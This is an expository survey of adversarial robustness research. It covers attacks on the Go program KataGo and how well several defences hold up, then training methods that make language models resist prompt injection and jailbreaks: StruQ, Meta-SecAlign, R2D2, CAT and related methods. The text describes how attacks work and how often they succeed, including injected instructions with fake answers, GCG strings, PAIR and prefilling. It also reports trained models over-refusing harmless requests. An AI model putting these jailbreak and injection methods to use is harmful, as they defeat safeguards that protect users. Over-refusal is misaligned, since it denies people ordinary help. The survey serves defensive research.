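Artificial but unoptimised changes also gave mixed results. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020), adversarial training reduced performance on pictures altered by transformations such as elastic warps and waves. Instead, adding elastic warps to the training data improved performance against every other perturbation tested except Gaussian noise. This contrasts with the poor transfer from optimised warping and suggests that how developers choose examples within a family of changes can matter as much as the family.

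### The cyclic attack in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 points, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, learned mainly by playing against itself. To choose a move, it searches a tree of possible continuations. Each step of the search, called a visit, follows one line of play and uses a neural network to judge the resulting position, so more visits mean a more thorough search. With one visit, KataGo relies almost entirely on the network's immediate judgement. One version from late 2023 needs about 64 visits per move to exceed the best human ratings.

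*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attacking program that won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, and 72% when it used ten million. The attacker loses to human amateurs. It leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, but it evaluates the position wrongly until it is too late. One of the researchers learned to carry out this cyclic attack without a computer.

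Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether three defences could remove the weakness. Go should be a favourable case for defence because KataGo is far stronger than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well against attackers does not inherently conflict with playing well against other opponents. The threat model is all legal play, so it includes every winning strategy, whereas per-pixel training of image classifiers does not cover changes such as fog. If a defence fails in Go, either its training did not search legal play well enough or the program did not learn the right lesson from the strategies found.

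The attackers in the study could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters or compute its gradients. They trained by playing many games against a frozen copy of the defended program. They used 600 visits per move in all the tests.

### Training on hand-built positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to repair the weakness in December 2022. He started 0.08% of the self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more such positions. After a year of this training, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker.

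Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker against the repaired program. This took 8% of the compute used for the defence and raised the attacker's win rate from 0% back up to 92%. The new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one, and a human who knew how to answer one ring would also know how to answer the other.

They found another weakness by starting from an early version of the attacker that had not yet learned to use rings. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the attacker revives a group that had seemed lost. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but it was much less effective when KataGo searched more. KataGo was trained with this rule, and its network even received an input marking the moves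 the rule forbids.

The two weaknesses need different fixes. To resist variants of the cyclic attack, KataGo needed to generalize from the examples of rings it already had. Even many more ring positions might not have taught it about the gift attack.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic attack to the training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned an older cyclic attacker again. Using a larger, longer ring, it beat the May version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

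### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A fixed set of positions does not change with the attacker, so Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training the defended program and training the attacker, an approach that researchers now use for language models too. In each round, the defended program played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength. When its win rate stopped improving, they froze it and trained the attacker against it. They stopped training the attacker when it won most games at a chosen search level or reached a compute limit.

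In each round, the program quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it was training on, and it continued to beat the attackers from earlier rounds. It rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the attackers were weak at ordinary Go.

Then came attackers that the final program had not trained against. One was the last attacker in the series. Another, named after "atari", the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, started from the early version without rings and had no access to the programs from previous rounds. It discovered a cyclic attack anyway. The table compares these results with those from the other defences:

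| Defended program | Attacker | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute, as share of program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | under 5% |
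| After nine rounds | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The table lists the defended program's visits. With more search, the program largely defeated the atari and stalling attackers, but the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, even though that attacker had trained only against versions using up to 512 visits.

All nine attackers in the series exploited rings. They varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside, which hardly changed the problem for a human. The program seems to have learned how to answer particular configurations without learning the principle that connects them.

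Nine rounds of adversarial training made attacks harder. The separately trained attackers failed at search levels where the original attack had beaten the undefended program almost every time. The training also weakened ordinary play somewhat. The undefended program beat the defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, though the defended one was still clearly superhuman.

The compute percentages count everything that went into the defended program, including the 21,681 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip) that had already gone into training KataGo to play Go. Over the nine rounds, most of the compute for the defence went into finding attacks to train on. Training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, while training the defended program took only 282. The atari attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, about five times as much as all the defensive updates together. Breaking the program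 therefore took much less compute than building it, and repairing a known attack took even less.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other Go programs with the same weakness probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned from its own games and reached about the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits.

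Without further training, the original attacker beat the new transformer program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where there is less distance to cover. These results are strong evidence that convolution is not the sole cause. They are weak evidence of how much compute an attack needs, because the transformer was trained so briefly that the attacker's total compute was almost five times the transformer's.

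Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose a shared misjudgement. They did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They also cite a concurrent attempt to fix it, *ResTNet* (2024), which combines convolutional and transformer layers. It was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a set of cyclic positions, but it remained vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024.

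### From Go to language models

Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended applications. Part of the argument applies well to language models, because they also face attackers who adapt, and their users can enter far more kinds of input than the legal moves on a board. A developer who retests a model only on the attacks used in its training would see reassuring results, as KataGo's developer did against the original cyclic attack.

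The suspected cause of KataGo's weakness applies less well to language models. They learn from text by many people, so their training data probably includes the ideas that an attack involves. KataGo seems to have had no adequate concept of a ring, whereas GPT-4o evidently understood the past-tense requests it should have refused but failed to apply the refusal to them. This difference might make repairs generalise better in language models than in Go programs, but the Go experiments cannot show whether it does.

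Attackers also have different access to language models. In the Go study, they practised for hundreds or thousands of GPU-days against a program that never changed. A company that hosts a language model can limit queries, watch for repeated attempts and update the model. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind for Go. Anyone who downloads an open model can practise on it without these limits and also compute its gradients.

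A low attack success rate also protects a language model less than it protects a Go program. The atari attacker wins only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so it is a weak opponent in a match, but a jailbreak that works 4% of the time is still useful to someone who can keep trying.

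## Training on attacks written as text

Developers who train language models on attacks written as text can prepare a fixed set of attacks in advance or recompute the attacks as the model changes. KataGo's defenders had a similar choice and tried both ready-made positions and attackers that kept adapting to the program.

### Prepared injections: StruQ

Applications built on language models often combine the developer's instruction and outside data, such as an email, into one piece of text, so the model has no reliable way to tell which part to obey. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with ordinary software that processes the input before it reaches the model. The software puts the instruction and the data into separate fields, marks the fields with reserved tokens, and deletes anything in the data that could imitate those tokens.

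The model still has to learn to take instructions only from the first field. Chen and colleagues start from a base model, which can continue text but has had no training in following instructions. They fine-tune it on a standard set of examples, each with an instruction, usually some data, and a good answer. They leave half of the examples unchanged to preserve usefulness. In a quarter, they add a second instruction, taken from another example, to the end of the data. In the remaining quarter, they also put a fake answer and imitation field markers before the second instruction, so the first task looks finished. Examples without data also stay unchanged. The model is always trained to answer the original instruction. If the instruction is to summarise an email and the email ends by asking for a recipe, the model learns to write only the summary.

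Because the injected instructions come from the same set as the genuine ones, the model can't tell them apart by their content and has to use their position. An earlier defence, BIPIA, trained its model on specially written malicious instructions. In StruQ's tests, the BIPIA model still obeyed 54% of injections of one simple type, compared with 67% without the defence. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on such instructions can teach a model to distrust a certain style of instruction wherever it appears.

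StruQ was tested on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small models from 2023. With StruQ, every handwritten attack succeeded at most 2% of the time, although some had reached 96% on the undefended models. Answer quality hardly changed. Optimised attacks, which were not used in training, succeeded much more often. GCG's success rate fell only from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral. The rate for TAP, in which an attacker model writes and refines many candidate prompts, fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral.

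These two attacks took over 100 times as many GPU-hours as the others, and they tailored each injection to the task. TAP's injections were closely related to the genuine instruction in 68% of cases, whereas StruQ's training injections were random. Chen and colleagues suggest training on injections written for each task as a possible improvement.

Small changes to the prepared training set had large effects. In a comparison without the protective software, the best of six simple attacks succeeded 41% of the time on an undefended model. Training on added instructions alone lowered this to 16%, and including the fake answers lowered it to zero. When the researchers instead trained the model to reject inputs with the wrong field markers, the rate rose to 70%, and the model also rejected some harmless inputs.

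### A shortcut and its repair: Meta-SecAlign

*StruQ* shows the model only the answer it should give. A successor, *SecAlign* (2024), also shows it the answer an attacker would want, and trains it to prefer the first to the second. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{wanted}}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{wanted}}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{injected}}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{injected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

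Here x is the input with the injection, p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, β sets how strongly departures from that copy count, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the wanted answer relative to that of the answer to the injected instruction.

During training, SecAlign always put the injection at the end of the data. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools. Without any attack, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. They found that a model trained this way could learn to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent, that is often the user's request, since the developer's instructions come first. The model ignored the request and returned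 an empty reply.

Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It puts 45% of the injections at the start of the data and 45% at the end. The other 10% are fake-answer attacks, which have to come at the end. It also replaces the training set's answers, written by an early OpenAI model, with answers from the undefended model itself. The wanted answer is what that model writes without an injection, and the unwanted one is what it writes when given only the injected instruction. The table shows both changes on Llama-3.3-70B. SEP is a separate test of whether models follow instructions in their data.

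| Position of injections | Source of answers | AgentDojo tasks completed | Successful injections on SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 59.8% | 99.7% |
| End (SecAlign) | Early OpenAI model | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| End | Model itself | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| Start or end | Early OpenAI model | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 36.2% |
| Start or end (Meta-SecAlign) | Model itself | 84.5% | 4.0% |

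Either change alone left the model nearly useless as an agent, so the shortcut can't have been the only problem. Training on better answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, let many more injections succeed. Chen and colleagues think that when answers are in another model's style, some of the training goes into imitating that style instead of improving security. The rise above the undefended model's 59.8% was specific to this Llama model. On three other models, from 4 to 109 billion parameters, AgentDojo scores fell by one or two points.

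The training examples were general instructions with no tool use, but the protection carried over to agents. On InjecAgent, another test with tools, successful injections fell from 53.8% to 0.5%. The protection also extended to injections in new positions. Training had placed them only at the start or end of the text, but in a test with several injections blended into news articles, the success rate fell from 52.9% to zero. The model could still work with text that looks like instructions. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%.

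As with StruQ, optimised strings were harder to defend against. GCG still succeeded in 47.1% of cases on the 70-billion-parameter model, down from 98.1%, and in 20.7% on an 8-billion-parameter model, down from 87.0%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger searches used in later re-tests also succeed.

### Recomputing the attacks: R2D2

Both defences rely on software that labels the untrusted part of the input. A jailbreak comes from the user, in the field the model is supposed to obey, so the model has to judge the request itself. Neither defence updated its attacks during training, although *SecAlign* suggested optimising the injections against the model at every step.

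Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had already built an in-loop method for jailbreaks, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains a model against GCG strings. They introduced it in *HarmBench*, which is mainly a standard test of attacks and defences.

The main obstacle was computing time. GCG took about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 uses 8 attacks in each of its 500 training steps, so computing all 4,000 from scratch would take over 1,300 GPU-hours. Instead, it keeps a pool of 180 attacks and improves them during training. Each step draws 8 attacks from the pool, runs 5 GCG steps on them against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

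For each attack x, the loss is

$$-\log\big(1 - p_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)\big)\; -\; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

plus an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. The first term is large when the harmful answer is likely and close to zero when it is unlikely, so it stops pushing once it has done its work. The second makes a fixed refusal sentence more likely.

The table compares the R2D2-trained model with two others of about the same size. Zephyr-7B was trained from the same starting model with mostly the same code, and Llama 2 Chat had Meta's safety training instead of R2D2.

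| Attack | Zephyr-7B | With R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 resisted every attack they tried better than Zephyr did, but that the improvement was smallest against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. They concluded that developers may need to train on several different attacks.

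The comparison with Zephyr probably overstates the method's benefit. Zephyr complied with 83% of *HarmBench*'s standard harmful requests even in plain form, while R2D2 complied with 1%. Much of the gain against human-written jailbreaks may therefore come from learning to refuse harmful requests at all, which doesn't require training on optimised strings. Compared with Llama 2 Chat, a stronger baseline, R2D2 was clearly better against GCG but about five times as vulnerable to PAIR, so its advantage was largely confined to the kind of attack it had trained on. R2D2 also scored slightly lower in conversation, at 6.0 out of 10 compared with 6.5 for a standard instruction-tuned model from the same base.

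### Adversarial training at different model sizes

R2D2 was a test of one small model, so it could not show whether adversarial training works better on larger models. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) examined this with two families of open models. Pythia, from 2023, comes in ten sizes, which had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in this study. Qwen2.5, from 2024, is much more capable, and the researchers adversarially trained its versions with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

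They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels. This gives every attack a clear outcome, and even tiny models can do most of the tasks. There were six:

- detecting spam emails
- telling positive film reviews from negative ones
- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
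- checking whether two passwords match
- finding the longer of two words

Qwen2.5 did only the first four. An attack counted as successful if it made a model misclassify an input that the model had previously classified correctly.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On the film-review task, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, size made no visible difference.

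Howe and colleagues then trained the models in rounds. In each round, they ran GCG against the current model on 200 examples from the training data and added the results to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest clean. Once the pool was large enough to choose from, they favoured recent attacks and those with a high loss. They also increased the attack's strength from 8 GCG steps in the early rounds to 64 by the end, because a fixed attack would soon have stopped finding failures.

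On several tasks, attack success rates fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, they fell below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach the same robustness. They still needed more compute in total, because each attack and update takes more compute on a larger model.

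### Transfer to other strings

The transfer tests range from running the training attack for longer to placing strings in positions not used in training. The string is at the end of the input unless the table gives another position.

| Training attack | Test attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Protection carried over at all sizes |
| GCG | BEAST | Protection carried over at all sizes |
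| Random tokens | GCG | On small models, success fell from above 95% to below 75%; larger models gained less |
| GCG | GCG, 90% of the way through the prompt | Larger models kept most of their protection; smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG | GCG, at the start of the prompt | No size gained reliable protection |

The second and third rows show that the strength of the training attack matters, as it did for image classifiers. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple cue from the random strings, such as an odd ending, and that larger models had little left to gain from learning it. The good result against BEAST is less impressive than it looks because the researchers ran a weaker, faster version of the attack than its inventors had used against chatbots.

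Moving the attack string to another position changes the threat model. Larger models handled this change better, but the benefit of size varied by task. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model withstood strings placed 90% of the way through the text when classifying spam, but not when judging harmlessness, which is harder. The result for strings at the start is less certain than the others because the test took so much compute that the researchers ran it with only one random seed.

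Developers could vary the position during training, as Meta-SecAlign does. Its success against injections in the middle of articles is encouraging, but those injections were plain instructions, which are much easier to resist than GCG strings. Every attack in the table is a token string, so the results give no evidence about reworded requests or other natural inputs.

### Compute for attack and defence

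Howe and colleagues also asked whether defenders can outspend attackers. For each model size, they plotted the compute used for adversarial training against the compute an attacker then needs per input to reach a 2% success rate. On logarithmic axes the points lie roughly along a line, which corresponds to

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

where D is the defence compute, A is the attack compute, s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. Doubling D multiplies A by 2^s. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double its compute whenever the defender did. The slope was below 1 at every size they studied, so the attacker could keep up by spending less than twice as much.

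If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the defence compute would multiply the compute required for an attack by only 1.41. The defender would have to quadruple its compute to double the attacker's. The actual slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attacker used a method or position not included in the training.

The slope describes how the attacker's and defender's compute grow relative to each other, but not which is larger. Even a little adversarial training can be worthwhile, because the defender trains the model once while the attacker uses more compute for each input. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the compute used to build a Pythia model succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training with a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to build the model, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

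The argument that defenders will eventually have the advantage depends on c. Larger models had higher lines, so attackers needed more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defender doubles its training compute and also moves to a larger model whose line is 1.5 times as high. The attacker then needs 1.41 × 1.5 ≈ 2.1 times as much compute, a slightly larger increase than the defender's, even though the slope is still 0.5. Howe and colleagues argue that if the lines keep rising with model size, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending.

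That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters. It also holds the attack method fixed, and a more efficient search than GCG would lower every line. Better methods could also help the defender, since perturbing embeddings or activations finds training attacks with much less compute.

Another limit is that Howe and colleagues adversarially trained only classifiers. Companies use classifiers to filter what chatbots read and write, but a classifier has only two possible outputs, whereas a chatbot has to recognise a harmful request, refuse it, and still write useful answers to everything else. In their one test on generated text, the researchers attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones resisted GCG better. Those models had already been through their developer's own safety training, so the result doesn't show how much in-loop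 training would have added.

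## Training against perturbed embeddings and activations

Searching for attacks in text is slow because tokens have no in-between values. A gradient shows which way an embedding should move to make a harmful answer more likely, but a step in that direction almost never lands on another token's embedding. So each step of GCG runs the model on 512 candidate swaps to find the one that helps most. An attacker who can change the embeddings directly doesn't need to test candidates. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass and moves every token's embedding at once.

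A chatbot's users can only type text, so training on perturbed embeddings is worthwhile only if the protection carries over to typed attacks. Most experiments on this question date from 2024 and used open models that are now old and have 2 to 8 billion parameters.

### One update of CAT

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT), on which several later methods build. Each update uses 64 examples, of which 8 are harmful requests and 56 are ordinary conversations. Every harmful request x comes with a harmful answer and a short, fixed refusal. The update begins with an attack, which repeats this step ten times:

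$$\delta \;\leftarrow\; \delta + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}} \mid E(x)+\delta)\big)$$

Here E(x) is the list of the request's token embeddings, and δ is the perturbation, with one vector per token. The sign function replaces each coordinate of the gradient ∇ with +1 or −1, and η is the step size. Each perturbation vector can be at most ε long. For the models with 7 billion parameters, ε was 5% or 7.5% of the average length of a token embedding.

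Training then holds δ fixed and adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower

$$\tfrac12\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\; -\; \tfrac12\underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid E(x)+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}\; -\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

*MixAT* and Hu and colleagues also use the away and toward terms as their core loss. The utility term preserves ordinary behaviour, with x_u an ordinary request and y_u a good answer. In early experiments the away term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch off the away term once the harmful answer's log-probability drops below −5, and they limit the toward term in a similar way. They also tried R2D2's version of the away term but could not find a setting that left the model both robust and useful.

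A variant called CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) does without the ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y_{\text{harmful}}\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where p₀ is the frozen copy's probability for the request without the perturbation. The two logarithms together measure how far training has moved the model towards refusing, and β sets the target for that move. With β = 0.25 the target is 2. The loss is then lowest when the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer, under attack, are e² ≈ 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. Going past the target raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting into refusing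 everything.

### Counting the savings

Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 forward and backward passes to improve one attack in R2D2 and 20 in CAT. For the whole training run, they count 166 million passes for R2D2, 234,000 for CAT and 553,000 for CAPO, which attacks every example in its batch. By these counts, R2D2 needs about 700 times as many passes as CAT and 300 times as many as CAPO.

These ratios may be too high because they are based on R2D2 improving 32 attacks in each of 2,000 training steps, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 steps with 8 attacks each. With their figures, the same formula gives about 10 million passes, roughly 44 times CAT's total and 19 times CAPO's. The saving is still large enough to make attacks during training practical on a single GPU.

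### Results on typed attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models on 40 harmful requests from *HarmBench*. They used GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which repeatedly alters and recombines written jailbreak prompts. All three attacks produce text, so all are held-out. The table gives rates before and after training, and its last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

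| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
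| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

Protection against perturbed vectors clearly carried over to GCG's token strings, but much less reliably to PAIR's natural-language prompts. CAT hardly helped Mistral-7B against PAIR and did not help Phi-3-mini at all. The attack success rates are also imprecise, because with 40 requests even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

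The perturbations were necessary. When the researchers trained with the CAPO loss but without an attack, GCG's success rate changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points on either of two models. A single large attack step during training worked about as well against GCG as ten small ones. That test used only one model and one attack, so it can't rule out the weakness seen in image classifiers, where training on one-step attacks had failed.

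It is not obvious why CAT should help against GCG. CAT moves each embedding by a small fraction of its length. Replacing a token usually moves the embedding much further, and GCG also appends tokens to the request. CAT's training therefore covers practically none of GCG's strings. Fu and Wang's bound is one explanation, but it applies only to a much simplified transformer.

As further evidence, Xhonneux and colleagues report that among versions of Gemma trained with different settings, the loss under the embedding attack almost perfectly predicted the loss under GCG (r = 0.99). However, their p-value corresponds to only four models, all derived from the same original. The correlation also does not extend to other kinds of attack, such as inpainting, which usually succeeded when Hu and colleagues tried it on a model trained against perturbed embeddings.

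### Commands and polite questions

The last column of the table covers a fault that Xhonneux and colleagues noticed in adversarially trained models. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands, and the R2D2 model had learned to refuse commands in general, so it refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely. It answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless commands.

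The same shortcut weakened the model's safety. GCG succeeded on none of the 40 harmful requests against R2D2, but rewording the requests politely succeeded on 12.5% of them. CAT lowered the success rate of polite rewording from 52.5% to zero on Zephyr-7B and from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral-7B. These rates may be somewhat low, because the automatic judge missed several harmful answers.

Standard tests of usefulness had missed these refusals because they usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a user's message, and the models refuse far less without it. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions into the template, R2D2 refused 308 of them. The CAT version of Zephyr-7B refused 217, while the other CAT models refused at most 20. CAT also lowered every model's conversation score, with Zephyr-7B's falling from 7.3 to 5.5 out of 10.

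### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT and CAPO average the loss over all attacked examples in a batch, so a few requests on which the model still fails may have little influence. WARDEN, the reweighting method that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, addresses this by replacing the average with

$$\lambda\varepsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)$$

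Here L_i is the loss on example i, B is the number of attacked examples in the batch, and ε limits how far the weights can differ from equal weights. The small constant κ keeps the calculation stable, and λ controls the strength of the reweighting. Each example gets a weight proportional to e^(L_i/(λ+κ)). If three examples have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 71% of the weight when λ + κ = 1, but only 29% when λ + κ = 10.

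WARDEN can set λ separately for each batch by minimising the formula. The table shows this version's results on 40 *HarmBench* requests. The success rates are averages over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG.

| Model and base method | Average success, base → WARDEN | Harmless requests answered, base → WARDEN |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
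| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% → 6.3% | 90% → 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6% → 6.5% | 97.5% → 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate in every case, and lowered it most where the base method had left many failures. The improvement on Zephyr-7B with CAPO is hard to count as a success, because the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests. A version that learns λ gradually brought the average to zero on Llama-3-8B with CAT, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%.

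The strength of the reweighting mattered a lot. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, a fixed λ of 5 gave an average success rate of 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. Raising ε helped only up to about 0.1. Zhang and colleagues did not test PAIR, the attack CAT had been least reliable against, so it remains unknown whether harder training examples help against that attack.

Their experiments also tested CAT independently, with less favourable results than in the original study. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests without a defence, 30% against the CAT model its developers released, and 32.5% against a newly trained one. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported a fall from 42.5% to 5%. On Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, CAT still helped considerably, but GCG succeeded on 32.5% and 22.5% of requests against the retrained models, compared with 17.5% and 5% in the original study. Small samples can explain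 part of these differences, but probably not the loss of the effect on Llama-2-7B.

### Perturbing several layers at once

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed activations deeper in the model. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so perturbing them might affect the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour more directly than perturbing the input.

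For each request x, the training data contains a good completion y (a refusal) and a bad one ỹ (a harmful answer). Let f be the part of the model that turns the request into activations, and g the part that turns activations into output. The attack and the training step are then

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta^{(l)}\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_l} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big) \qquad\qquad \min_\theta\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

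The method is targeted because its attack searches for the perturbation that makes the bad completion most likely. Training then teaches the model to give the good completion anyway. In earlier latent adversarial training, the perturbation only pushed the model away from the good completion. This worked about as well against some attacks but much worse against others. In the jailbreak experiments, training also pushes the model away from the bad completion, as CAT does.

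On Llama-2-7B, the attack perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. It used projected gradient descent to find the perturbations, with a separate limit ε_l on the Euclidean length of the perturbation at each layer l. It changed activations only at the request's tokens, not at the answer's. Sheshadri and colleagues combined this attack with CAT's embedding attack and with ordinary training on harmless conversations. They also used latent attacks to remove backdoors and dangerous knowledge.

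For Llama-3-8B, the combined method was compared with refusal training, which uses the same pairs of completions but no attack. A prefilling attack writes the beginning of the model's answer for it. A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, and the version used here also adds a GCG string.

| | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
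| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement, except against PAIR, where it seems to have made the model somewhat easier to attack. Perturbing the vectors helped most against PAIR, which is encouraging because PAIR's prompts bear so little resemblance to the training perturbations. The experiment does not separate the effect of perturbing activations from that of perturbing embeddings, because the Llama-3 model was trained against both attacks together.

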